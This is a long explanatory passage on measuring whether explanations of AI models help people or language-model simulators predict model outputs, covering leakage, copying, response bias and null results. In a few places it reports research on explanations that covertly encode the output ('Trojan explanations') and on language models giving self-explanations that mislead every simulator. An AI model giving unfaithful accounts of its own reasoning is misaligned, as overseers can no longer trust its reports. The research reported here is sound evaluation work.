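When Pre accuracy is high, normalised gain divides a small number by another small number, so a slight error in either accuracy can change the result a great deal. In the next table, the true normalised gain is 40% in both rows, and the only thing that varies is an error of 2 points in the measured Pre accuracy:

| True accuracies | Gain if measured Pre is 2 points too low | Gain if measured Pre is 2 points too high |
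|---|---|---|
| 60% to 76% | 43% | 37% |
| 95% to 97% | 57% | 0% |

An error of 2 points is not unusual. In the review study, the standard errors of the Pre accuracies were between 1.5 and 1.7 points, even with about 80 people per group. A ceiling below 100% makes the problem worse, because it leaves less room above the Pre accuracy and researchers have to estimate it too.

Losses near the ceiling can also look enormous. Normalised gain can't go above 100%, but a fall from 95% to 85% gives −200%. One such loss can outweigh several gains in an average.

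Normalised gain often doesn't work for individual participants. Someone who gets 9 out of 10 items right in the first round has a gain of 100% if she gets one more right in the second, and −100% if she gets one fewer. If she starts with 10 out of 10, the formula divides by zero. If participants' true accuracy is 73%, about one in five would get at least 9 out of 10 right in the first round by chance. Researchers should therefore calculate normalised gain from group averages, as Hake did with whole courses.

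## Can the effect be large although people have not understood the model?

Yes, and the simplest case is an explanation that contains the answer. Suppose every "explanation" of a movie-review classifier says either "The output is positive" or "The output is negative". People who see this while predicting the output will score 100%. If they scored 60% without it, the explanation effect is 40 points, the largest possible from that starting accuracy. When the explanations are removed, they will score 60% again, because they have learned nothing about how the model classifies reviews.

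This problem is called leakage: an explanation gives away the output without showing how the model works.

### Hidden and ordinary leaks

An explanation can leak the model's output in ways that are hard to see. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) describes an explanation that highlights the first word of a text if the output is 0 and the second word if it is 1. The highlighted word looks like evidence, but it reveals the output only through its position. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls such cases Trojan explanations.

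The code can arise without anyone designing it. Some methods train one network to select parts of an input and another to predict the output from the selected parts. The selecting network can classify the input itself and convey the result through which parts it selects. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) includes a proof that selecting a single feature can be enough to convey the class, if the classification is free of noise and there are at least as many features as classes.

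People would probably miss an arbitrary code like this. They are more likely to benefit when an explanation leaks the output in ordinary language. If a model justifies its output with "the acting is superb", we can guess that the output was positive without reading the review.

Explanations written by people also leak the answer. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), Hase, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a language model could guess an answer from a human-written explanation alone. It succeeded about 85% of the time for commonsense questions and about 97% of the time for questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Hase and colleagues don't consider this a fault, since a good reason for an answer usually points to that answer. But this leakage means a rise in accuracy could come from the reason or just from the answer it reveals.

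### Which tests allow leakage?

An explanation that only states the output is a useful test case, because a sound design should give it an effect of zero:

| What people see when they predict | Effect of an explanation that only states the output |
|---|---|
| The test item and its explanation | Accuracy rises to 100% |
| The test item alone, after studying other items with their outputs and explanations | None |
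| An altered item, plus the original with its output and explanation | None |
| An altered item, plus the original with its explanation but not its output | Large if most alterations leave the output unchanged |

The second and third rows describe Hase and Bansal's forward and counterfactual tests. In both, people already know the outputs that the explanations would reveal.

The last row shows how an explanation of one input can reveal the output on another. Suppose 80% of the altered items have the same output as the original. People who know nothing about the model guess and score 50%. When the explanations reveal the original output, they repeat it and score 80%. Hase and Bansal avoided this by showing the original output in both rounds.

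An explanation of the original output can reveal the answer for the altered item, even when people already know that output. Decision-boundary explanations carry this risk because they show other versions of the input and how the model classifies them. For the "bittersweet" review in Hase and Bansal's study, the explanation showed a version that began "A sappy film" and was classified as negative. The test item began "A teary film" and was also negative, so a participant could have guessed correctly from the resemblance. However, no method improved accuracy on that item.

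A language model's explanation could leak answers in the same way. Suppose a model explains that a cheetah could not outrun a car, and adds that sports cars are faster still. That remark gives away the model's answer to a follow-up question about sports cars. People do learn something about the model from it, but their accuracy on that question can't show whether they could predict the model's answers about, say, horses and motorcycles.

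### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase and colleagues proposed a score that separates explanations that leak from those that don't. They used a language model as the simulator, which made three predictions for each item: one from the input alone, one from the explanation alone, and one from both. If the prediction from the explanation alone was correct, they counted the explanation as leaking. The calculation is then:

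Effect in each group = accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input alone

Leakage-adjusted simulatability = ½ × (effect for leaking explanations + effect for non-leaking explanations)

The two groups count equally, however many explanations each contains. Otherwise the leaking group, which is usually much larger, would dominate the result.

Here is an invented example with 100 items:

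| Explanations | Items | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 56 (70%) | 76 (95%) | +25 |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 (60%) | 7 (35%) | −25 |
| All | 100 | 68 (68%) | 83 (83%) | +15 |

The raw effect is 15 points, but the adjusted score is ½ × (25 − 25) = 0. The explanations improved people's predictions when they gave away the model's output and made them worse when they didn't.

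The adjustment made a large difference in Hase and colleagues' own results on commonsense questions. The table shows the simulator's accuracy with explanations and the adjusted score, with its 95% confidence interval:

| Source of the explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Adjusted score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 ± 3.8 |
| A model that justified its answers afterwards | 92.3% | −1.3 ± 4.0 |
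| The same kind of model, trained to help the simulator without leaking | 87.7% | 3.1 ± 3.8 |

The simulator was most accurate when given the model's ordinary justifications, yet those justifications had an adjusted score near zero. Training against leakage reduced the share of leaking explanations from 86% to 75%, but the improvement in the adjusted score was not statistically significant.

### What the adjustment misses

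The adjustment limits the influence of leaks but doesn't remove it, because leaking explanations still count for half of the score. If explanations that just state the answer raise accuracy in the leaking group from 70% to 100%, they add 15 points to the adjusted score.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) found in *REV* that explanations that merely combine the question and the answer receive high adjusted scores. Their example is a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, with the explanation that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) found the same in *RORA* on a set of true-or-false questions, where such restatements scored 13.1 points and lists of relevant facts compiled by people scored only 2.4.

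Both papers propose alternatives. *REV* measures how much an explanation adds to a bare restatement, instead of comparing it with no explanation. *RORA* identifies words that give away the answer and trains the simulator to ignore them. With this method, the lists of facts scored higher than the restatements.

The test for leakage also misclassifies some explanations. Three members of Hase's team repeated the simulator's task by hand on 600 items. They could guess the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that the simulator had classified as non-leaking. The simulator can also classify an explanation as leaking after guessing the answer by luck. With three equally likely answers, this would happen a third of the time for an empty explanation.

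The non-leaking group isn't a neutral sample, because it includes explanations that point to the wrong answer and so don't reveal the right one. For example, one question asked when people buy more products. The chosen answer was "economic boom", but the explanation was "being able to use", another of the options. Such an explanation is likely to lower accuracy, so a low adjusted score can come from a few misleading explanations as well as from leaks in the rest.

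The score becomes unstable when nearly all explanations leak. If 97% leak, each non-leaking explanation counts about 32 times as much as each leaking one. If they all leak, the score is undefined because there is no non-leaking group to average.

### Help that disappears with the explanation

An explanation can help people predict a model without giving away the answer and still leave them with no lasting knowledge of the model. The forward test measures what people remember for at least a few minutes. In the counterfactual test, however, the explanation stays in view, so a large effect doesn't show that people could predict the model without it.

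Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested both situations in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, with 236 people who estimated house prices. At first, participants saw an AI's price prediction, and some also saw an explanation. One kind of explanation gave ranges of feature values that would change the prediction. People who saw these ranges estimated the true price more accurately than people who saw only the prediction. Participants then estimated the AI's predictions for new houses without help, and no group did significantly better than another.

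*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) found that lasting gains depended on whether people had to work out the answer themselves. Participants decided which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. For each fact about nutrition, they answered one question before receiving help, one with help, and one afterwards. The help came from a simulated AI that was always right. In every version, it explained a relevant fact, such as that avocados are high in fat, and in some versions it also recommended an answer.

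The table shows the average improvement on a scale similar to normalised gain, where 1 is the largest possible. The figures in brackets are for questions on which the same people received no help:

| Help | Improvement with help | Improvement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 (0.17) | 0.21 (0.19) |
| Recommendation and explanation, after people gave their own answer | 0.39 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.16) |
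| Explanation only | 0.42 (0.16) | 0.34 (0.14) |

All three kinds of help improved people's answers while the help was available. Only people who got the explanation without a recommendation learned significantly more than people who got no help, and a second experiment confirmed this. People who had the recommended answer could use it without thinking about the explanation. The participants were learning about food, not a model, but the same could happen in a simulation test that displays the model's output next to the explanation.

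The difference may matter more over longer periods. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites a month-long study in which talking with an AI helped people judge claims more accurately while it was available. Their accuracy without the AI fell over the four weeks, but the study had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the AI caused the decline.

### Copying the model's answers

A study of image labelling shows how people can agree with a model more often without learning to predict it. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) asked 1,200 people to identify three easily confused species of wild bee. Each person labelled ten images alone, ten with a model's help, and ten more alone.

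Six groups of 200 people all saw the model's prediction during the second task. One group saw nothing else, and another also saw the model's confidence. The other four saw the confidence and an explanation. Two of these four saw which visual concepts, such as a fuzzy texture, were relevant to the prediction, and the other two saw similar images from the training data.

People identified the bees more accurately with the model's help, but seeing explanations along with its predictions was not noticeably better than seeing the predictions alone. In the third task, accuracy returned to about its original level in every group. Chiaburu and colleagues found no significant lasting gain, though they note that people may have been tired by then. No group did all three tasks without help, so we can't tell whether fatigue hid some learning.

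People's answers matched the model's 57.3% of the time without help and 71.9% of the time with it. That is a rise of 14.6 points, more than any explanation effect in Hase and Bansal's study. But people could see the model's answer, so they could raise their agreement just by copying it. If a person copies the answer on a share *c* of the images and judges the others as before, then:

Agreement = *c* + (1 − *c*) × 57.3%

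People could reach 71.9% by copying on about 34% of the images. Copying would also make them more accurate whenever the model is better at the task than they are, without teaching them anything about bees or the model.

The images that the model got wrong show the cost of copying. This is how often each group gave the same wrong answer:

| What people saw | Agreement with wrong predictions |
|---|---|
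| Prediction only | 47.3% |
| Prediction and confidence | 52.3% |
| Explanations based on concepts (two methods) | 47.7% and 45.3% |
| Explanations based on similar images (two methods) | 63.0% and 69.1% |

Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that explanations tend to make people copy the model even when it is wrong. Their figures support this for similar images but not for concepts. Similar images may be especially persuasive because people can see the resemblance even when the prediction is wrong.

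Written explanations can have a similar influence. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 320 people saw a language model's predictions about people's incomes or students' grades. Participants followed the predictions more often when a neutrally worded explanation came with them, but their decisions were no more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that this was because explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with correct ones.

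Participants in both studies had to give the true answer, not the model's, so neither study was a simulation test. Copying would be even more effective in a simulation test, because the score is agreement with the model. Anyone who can see the output and copies it every time gets 100%.

### Saying "positive" more often

Explanations can also change people's answering habits when the model's output is hidden. For example, a participant who sees many explanations that highlight words of praise might start to predict "positive" more often, regardless of the review. Psychologists call this general preference for one answer "response bias".

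In this example, the model's output is positive for 80 of 100 test reviews. The participant can't tell the two kinds of review apart. She predicts "positive" for half of each kind before the explanations and for 90% of each kind afterwards:

| | Model's output is positive (80 reviews) | Model's output is negative (20 reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| She predicts "positive" | **40 → 72** | 10 → 18 |
| She predicts "negative" | 40 → 8 | **10 → 2** |

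Her correct predictions (in bold) rise from 50 to 74, an explanation effect of 24 points, although she is no better at telling which reviews the model will classify as positive.

If *q* is the share of outputs that are positive, and she becomes more likely to say "positive" by the same amount *d* for both kinds of review, the effect is:

Explanation effect = *d* × (2*q* − 1)

In this example, her accuracy rises by 40 × (1.6 − 1) = 24 points. If only 20% of the outputs were positive, the same change would lower her accuracy by 24 points. With equal numbers of positive and negative outputs, as in Hase and Bansal's tests, the change would not affect her accuracy.

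Researchers can detect this by reporting accuracy separately for each output. In the example, her accuracy rises from 50% to 90% on positive outputs and falls from 50% to 10% on negative ones. The average of the two stays at 50%, which shows that she is still guessing.

Balancing gives less protection when people can already partly predict the model. Suppose a participant has a rough sense of how positive each review will look to the model, but says "positive" only when she is very sure. She might say it for 52% of the positive outputs and 5% of the negative ones, for an accuracy of about 73% on a balanced set. If she becomes less cautious, those figures could change to 80% and 20%, raising her accuracy to 80%. In the standard statistical model of such decisions, both patterns can come from the same ability to tell the outputs apart. The explanation effect would be about 7 points, even though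 only her caution had changed.

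## Can a good explanation show no effect?

A good explanation can easily show no effect, because it raises a person's score only if five things go right:

1. The explanation is faithful, meaning it reflects what actually produced the model's output.
2. The person understands it as intended.
3. She remembers it until the test, unless it stays in view.
4. She can work out from it what the model will output on a new input.
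5. The test items depend on what she has learned, and include some that she would otherwise get wrong.

If any step fails completely, the effect is zero. Partial failures also compound. Suppose an explanation would raise accuracy by 30 points if all five steps succeeded, and each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others. All five then succeed about 33% of the time, so the effect shrinks to about 10 points.

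Null results are common. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps for image models. Of the 47 that compared heatmaps with no explanation, 55.3% reported a benefit, 70.2% no effect and 29.8% harm. The shares overlap because one study can report different results for different conditions or measures.

### Explanations that don't bear on the question

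Hase and Bansal's "bittersweet" item shows that an accurate explanation of one output may not help people predict another. According to the anchor rule, the word "bittersweet" made a positive output almost certain for the original review. But participants had to predict the output for a version with "teary" in its place.

The rule may be true, but it gives a sufficient condition for a positive output, and the question was whether that condition was also necessary. The prototype explanation was a similar review, which praised a director for handling a screenplay's "sappier elements". Because no important words were marked in it, participants couldn't tell which changes would make the two reviews dissimilar.

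Hong and Roth's participants wrote down how they made their predictions, and their notes help show when an explanation bears on a question. One explanation described programs that give eligible students free or cheaper school lunches, and a participant applied this directly to a follow-up question about who is guaranteed lunch at school. The conclusion of another explanation was that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align". The follow-up question changed the conditions, and the participant wrote that they weren't sure what the robot would think. When a follow-up was close to the original question, the explanation often only confirmed what people already expected.

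Explanations raised the 28 participants' accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%. The effect ranged from −2 to 6 percentage points depending on the type of follow-up question, but with 100 predictions per type, these differences could be due to chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that increase could come from seeing the questions a second time, which the study couldn't rule out because it had no control group. Still, participants seem to have found the explanations much more relevant than they were.

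### An explanation that contained the answer

If an explanation gives people the answer, their accuracy should rise sharply. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested this with 43 people who had some machine learning experience.

In the first task, participants saw 32 examples of the outputs of two models that were both supposed to detect trains and buses. One had been trained on mislabelled images and mostly detected cars, vans and trucks. Participants then judged which model was more likely to be right about each of 12 new images, and which they would deploy in three situations. In the second task, they predicted whether a single model's output would change if part of an image was blurred.

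Some participants saw heatmaps from SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. Others saw "oracle" heatmaps, which the researchers drew using simple rules. If a model had detected a train or bus, its oracle map highlighted a vehicle, or a rectangular area if there was no vehicle. If the model hadn't detected a train or bus, the map highlighted some other object in the first task and random areas in the second. The difference between the two models' maps always indicated the correct answer in the first task. In the second, the maps were useful but not sufficient to answer every question.

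The table shows the results for people who saw heatmaps during the questions as well as with the examples:

| Heatmaps | Which model is right? | Will the output change? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle | 75.6% | 68.1% |

Accuracy with the oracle was about 8 points higher in the first task and 11 points higher in the second, but neither difference was significant (p = .249 and .171). Each group had only about six people. A rough calculation gives 95% intervals of −5 to 21 points and −5 to 27 points for these differences. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes that each person's answers are independent of one another, as the published intervals also appear to do.

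The study therefore doesn't show that the oracle was useless. The oracle group's accuracy is more informative than its gain. Anyone who could read the maps should have scored close to 100% on the questions about individual images, but the upper end of the group's interval for the whole task was about 85%. Participants had to work out what the highlighting meant from the examples, and they interpreted it in very different ways. One person who had seen oracle maps thought a model looked for "long horizontal smears".

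Im and colleagues treat the oracle as a rough upper limit on how much heatmaps could help. It is an upper limit on the information in a heatmap, but not on how easy the heatmap is to read. It also works like a positive control in a laboratory, a sample known to contain the substance being tested for. If the test misses the substance there, negative results on other samples are weak evidence that they don't contain it. The study couldn't clearly detect a benefit from maps that contained the answer, so its null results for SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM are weak evidence about those methods.

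The researchers also report, on thin evidence from small groups, that explanations helped people describe the models more accurately, which would suggest that the test missed some real understanding. In the first task, 5 of the 12 people with the oracle (41.7%) mentioned one model's errors on cars and other vehicles, compared with 1 of the 6 people without explanations (16.7%).

In the second task, by contrast, people without explanations were the most likely to mention the simplest pattern, which was that blurring didn't change negative outputs. Five of the 6 mentioned it, compared with 4 of the 12 who saw the oracle and 3 of the 24 who saw ordinary heatmaps.

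### People who could change outputs but not predict them

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave people a second task alongside prediction. The two tasks led to very different conclusions about the same explanations.

The 173 participants worked with models that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People get this right only about 60% of the time, so their own judgement was unlikely to help or hinder them much. For each review, participants first guessed the model's output. They then had three minutes to edit the review to flip the output, without changing what the review said about the stay. The model's output and confidence updated as they typed.

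Each person worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. Explanations appeared only in training, after the person had guessed. A test review followed every two training reviews so that people had less to remember.

Most groups worked with BERT, a neural language model. One kind of explanation came from a much simpler "student" model, which gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights. The researchers trained it to imitate BERT's outputs on about 13,700 other hotel reviews, and it matched 88.2% of them. One group saw words highlighted according to the student's weights. Another also saw a list of global cue words, the 20 words that counted most towards each class.

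| Explanations in training | Simulation accuracy | Outputs flipped in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients (another way to score words) | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Student's weights | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| Student's weights and global cue words | 55.7% | **31.6%** |

No explanation, including LIME and the global cue words, significantly improved simulation accuracy. But people who had seen the cue words flipped about two and a half times as many outputs as the control group, while people who had seen LIME flipped no more than the control group.

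People can change an output they can't predict, because changing it requires less knowledge. Suppose a model adds up the weights of all the words in a review and outputs "fake" if the total is above zero. A participant knows a few of the weights, and in this review they add up to 0.6. The other words add an unknown amount, which varies around zero with a standard deviation of 2. If she predicts "fake", she will be right only about 62% of the time. But if she can lower the total by 1.5 by swapping a few words, she will flip about 47% of the reviews like this one that the model classified as fake.

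Arora and colleagues argue that predicting outputs is too difficult for people who have seen only a few examples, and that researchers should also use editing tasks. Their results support this, with two qualifications. First, simulation accuracy includes guesses from both training and test, even the first guess, which people made before seeing any explanation. This would dilute any improvement that built up over the session. Second, people could see the model's confidence while they edited test reviews, so they could try one remembered word after another until one worked. The control group had the same feedback, so the cue words did help, but they may have helped only by giving people a good list of words to try.

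The null result for prediction still matters. The 95% interval for the effect of the cue words on simulation accuracy runs from −6.9 to 3.6 points, so a large gain is unlikely. The cue words would have been little help to someone who needs to know when the model will misclassify a review.

The editing data also help show where each explanation failed. If participants had ignored the highlighting, about 20% of their edits would have been on the top fifth of highlighted words. With LIME, 67% of people's first substitutions were on those words, more than with any other method. So people did use LIME, but editing the words it highlighted did little to lower BERT's confidence, which suggests that the problem was probably the content of the explanation.

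Integrated gradients helped people while they could see the highlighting. In training, people who saw it flipped 23.6% of the model's outputs, compared with 15.0% in the control group. In the test, without the highlighting, the figures were 13.6% and 12.4%. The explanations contained something useful, but people didn't carry it over to new reviews, even though a test review came after every two training reviews.

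### Where a model looks and what it detects there

Colin and colleagues used the same procedure for three image tasks and found clear benefits in two of them. The table shows the overall Utility scores, where 1 means that the heatmaps made no difference. Scores in bold come from methods that significantly improved accuracy:

| Heatmap method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
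| Saliency | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The best method on huskies and wolves had the lowest score on foxes. Saliency was among the worst methods on huskies and wolves but among the best on leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that Saliency's results differed because the husky classifier relied on the background, while the leaf classifier relied on fine details, such as veins or edges. Saliency maps show fine details more clearly than large areas, which they break up into scattered patches that are hard to read.

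For the foxes, the researchers considered whether the heatmaps were less faithful or more complicated than in the other tasks, but neither seemed to explain the failure. They think the more likely reason is that heatmaps show where the important part of an image is, but not what about it matters. People can guess the rule when a heatmap highlights snow behind a husky, but when it highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, they still don't know whether the classifier responds to the ears' length, shape or colour.

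To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The more similar the regions, the less the heatmaps helped. This fits the explanation, but the comparison covers only three tasks, which also differ in other ways. For example, the husky classifier followed a simple rule, while the fox classifier had learned to recognise many kinds of object. Nobody knows what rule, if any, would explain why it confused the two foxes.

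A follow-up study, *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022), allows a more direct test. Its explanations show both what a network detects in an image and where. The method finds visual patterns that recur inside the network, shows typical image fragments for each, and marks where they appear in a new image. For example, one classifier labelled a picture of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. According to CRAFT, the classifier had detected "dirt" and "ski pants", which often appear in pictures of people shovelling snow.

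With CRAFT, average accuracy on huskies and wolves was 94.5%, compared with 61.6% without explanations. On leaves, it was 86.1%, compared with 75.2%. But on foxes, it was 52.2%, compared with 59.9%, and Fel and colleagues note that no method has yet beaten the no-explanation baseline there.

So information about what the classifier detects can help a great deal, but its absence can't be the whole reason why heatmaps failed on the foxes. CRAFT may have described the wrong patterns, or the difference between the foxes may be too subtle for people to learn from 15 examples. (The baseline figures come from the original study, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.)

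### Are more faithful explanations more useful?

Many developers of explanation methods test faithfulness automatically, without human participants. A common test, Deletion, removes the pixels that a heatmap marks as most important, one group after another. If the classifier's score for its original output falls quickly, the heatmap counts as faithful.

Colin and colleagues compared these scores with their human results and found a weak relation, possibly a negative one. Some of the least useful heatmaps for huskies and leaves were among the most faithful by this measure. Müller also found that automated quality scores typically don't match the results of user studies.

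*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar mismatch for explanations based on concepts, with language models as the predictors. One method of extracting concepts scored higher on several standard measures, but its concepts were less useful for predicting the model.

Faithfulness could still be important. A complete list of a neural network's parameters would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to predict an output. Once explanations are faithful enough, making them easier to understand may help people more than making them more faithful. The relation could also be weak because Deletion is a poor measure of faithfulness. Removing pixels produces unnatural images. The result also depends on what replaces the pixels, which favours heatmap methods that use the same replacement internally. Six methods per task are too few to distinguish between these possibilities.

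### Two readings of a zero

If a study measures an effect close to zero, precisely enough to rule out a large benefit, then either the explanation is useless to these participants on these items, or the test is too hard or too coarse to detect what they learned.

A test can miss an explanation's effect if it records only whether each prediction was right. For example, an explanation might raise a participant's estimate of the chance that the model will label a review "fake" from 20% to 45%. She has learned something, but her score stays the same because she still predicts "genuine".

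Results for other explanations in the same test can help show whether a null result is due to the explanation or the test. People reached 94.5% on the husky task with CRAFT, so the task can detect a useful explanation. Saliency's score of 1.06 on that task is therefore evidence that it gave these participants little help. No explanation has worked on the fox task, so the null results there might be due to the explanations, the test or both.

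Three kinds of further data would help:

| Further data | If the explanation is the problem | If the test is the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with an explanation known to be clear and sufficient, such as the model's rule in plain words | Accuracy rises | Accuracy stays the same |
| Results of an easier or finer task with the original explanation, such as editing inputs | Still no benefit | A benefit appears |
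| Accuracy on only those items for which the explanation implies a correct answer | Still no benefit | A benefit appears |

Researchers can make the first comparison only if they know the model's rule, so it works best with models they have built to follow one. Asking participants what they think an explanation means would also show whether they misunderstood it or understood it but couldn't apply it.

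Both readings can be partly right. In the hotel study, the editing task showed that the cue words helped, which the prediction task had missed, but it showed no benefit from LIME.

### What does a negative effect show?

People who ignore an explanation should predict the model about as well as people who never saw it. So if a study with a control group finds a reliable negative effect, the explanations must have changed people's predictions, and the test was sensitive enough to detect the change. But this doesn't prove the explanations were false.

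In the study by Im and colleagues, people who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps during the questions correctly picked the better model 48.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for people who saw no explanations. The difference fell just short of significance (p = .010, against a corrected threshold of .0083). Yet people who saw SmoothGrad only with the examples scored 80.0%, the highest of any group.

These groups had five or six members, so the contrast may be exaggerated. But participants' comments suggest a reason for it. Across all the methods, 7 of the 18 people who saw heatmaps only with the examples said they compared new images with similar examples, but only 1 of the 18 who also saw heatmaps during the questions mentioned this. The heatmaps may have distracted people from a strategy that worked better.

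Explanations can also make predictions worse in some cases even when their average effect is positive. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations improved predictions overall for every model tested. But on a set of moral dilemmas, explanations from the language model Gemma 3 12B had a normalised gain of −30.4% (interval −44.9% to −17.4%). The paper calls such results unfaithfulness, which is plausible, but a true explanation of one decision could also mislead a predictor who applies it too broadly.

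The same explanations can help some people and harm others, depending on how well they predict the model without them. Suppose the explanations point to the right output 70% of the time, and people always follow them. Someone who would have been right 60% of the time gains 10 percentage points, and someone who would have been right 85% of the time loses 15.

*Would this change your answer?* reports a similar pattern with language models as predictors. After training to explain themselves, models gave explanations that helped weak simulators and hurt strong ones. In this case, there was separate evidence that the content was at fault. The explanations made confident, specific claims about what would change the model's output, and many such claims were wrong when the researchers tested them directly.

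## Does the measure still work when a language model does the predicting?

When a language model does the predicting, the explanation effect still shows whether explanations contain something that helps predict the task model. But the size of the effect depends on which predictor researchers choose and what that predictor already knows, and there is little evidence that people gain as much from the same explanations.

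### How the automated test works

Most automated studies use a version of the counterfactual test. The simulator predicts each output once without the explanation and once with it, in separate runs.

A simulator keeps no memory between runs, so practice, fatigue and earlier answers can't affect its predictions. The run without the explanation is therefore a true baseline, which human studies can only approximate with a control group.

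Using language models as simulators also makes large studies easier to run. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, five simulators predicted the outputs of 18 language models on 7,000 altered inputs, with and without explanations. They made about 1.26 million predictions, compared with 2,166 responses in Hase and Bansal's study. But because all of these predictions come from five simulators, they are weak evidence of how well a very different simulator would do.

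Chen and colleagues were already using machine learning models as predictors in 2022. They trained a separate one on each kind of explanation to find out which kinds were worth testing on people. In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to predict a model's answers to yes-or-no questions on twelve safety-related topics. None of the explanation methods they tested beat the control without explanations when results were averaged over the topics.

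### Evidence that self-explanations help

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models classified cases from seven public datasets, for example by whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to quit. Each altered input was another case from the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features, such as the patient's age and type of chest pain. These inputs are more natural than the randomly altered sentences in Hase and Bansal's study.

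Every model's explanations made the five simulators more accurate on average, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points depending on the model. That is 11.0% to 36.5% of the largest possible improvement. The benefit also varied by dataset, from 6.0% of the possible improvement on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

Any sensible text about heart disease might help a simulator, whichever model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows normalised gains for the three strongest models in each family:

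| Model family | Model's own explanations | Another model's explanations | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

The models' own explanations consistently improved predictions more than explanations from other models did, which the paper presents as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But the other models' explanations still produced 88% to 95% of the same gain, so most of the benefit comes from information that isn't specific to the model. Different models may weigh symptoms in similar ways, or the text may help the simulator reason about the case.

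Even the remaining difference doesn't require a model to observe its own workings. A model that treats age as very important in heart disease will probably mention age in its explanations and also rely on it in its answers. It can do both just by giving age consistent weight.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* had a similar result for questions about short passages of text. Llama-3's chains of thought raised the simulator's accuracy by 24.0 points when it predicted Llama-3, and by 18.2 points on average when it predicted other models. In one case, the chain of thought contained useful information that was mainly about the passage, namely that it never mentions an "Office of Eastern Medicine". The simulator then correctly predicted that the task model would find a question about the founding of that office unanswerable.

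### Explanations that misled every simulator

Some self-explanations led all five simulators to the wrong prediction. The share ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, and was between 6% and 9% for most of the larger models.

In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that, because the numbers on both sides were equal, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it made the car swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same dilemma.

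The researchers checked whether models' explanations are more likely to mislead when sensitive characteristics are involved. On the income data, the risk of a misleading explanation was higher when the altered case differed in education or occupation, but not when it differed in sex, race or age. This suggests that the models had trouble describing how they used complicated features, rather than that they were hiding bias.

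Some of these explanations may be true. Each model answered each question only once, and a model can give an unusual answer by chance. When it does, an explanation that correctly describes what the model usually does will mislead every simulator. For Qwen3-32B, someone who always predicted the most common answer would still be wrong about 6% of the time, and the share of misleading explanations was 7.4%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were about 3% and 6.2%.

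### A weaker simulator appears to gain more

Hong and Roth had two language models, GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4.1, predict how GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3 would answer yes-or-no questions of general knowledge. Explanations raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5's predictions by about 31 points on average, and of GPT-4.1's by about 15. Chains of thought and justifications written after the answer helped about equally.

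Declined questions count as wrong, and as we saw with GPT-3.5, much of the improvement came from declining less often. The next table shows the same for GPT-4.1 as it predicted GPT-4's answers with and without chains of thought. The last column treats each declined question as a coin flip:

| Follow-up questions | Attempted | Right, as a share of all questions | Effect (points) | Effect with coin flips |
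|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words such as "all" made stronger or weaker | 39.2% → 66.1% | 32.9% → 56.3% | 23.4 | about 10 |
| Written freely by GPT-4 | 76.8% → 91.9% | 66.0% → 80.9% | 14.9 | about 7 |
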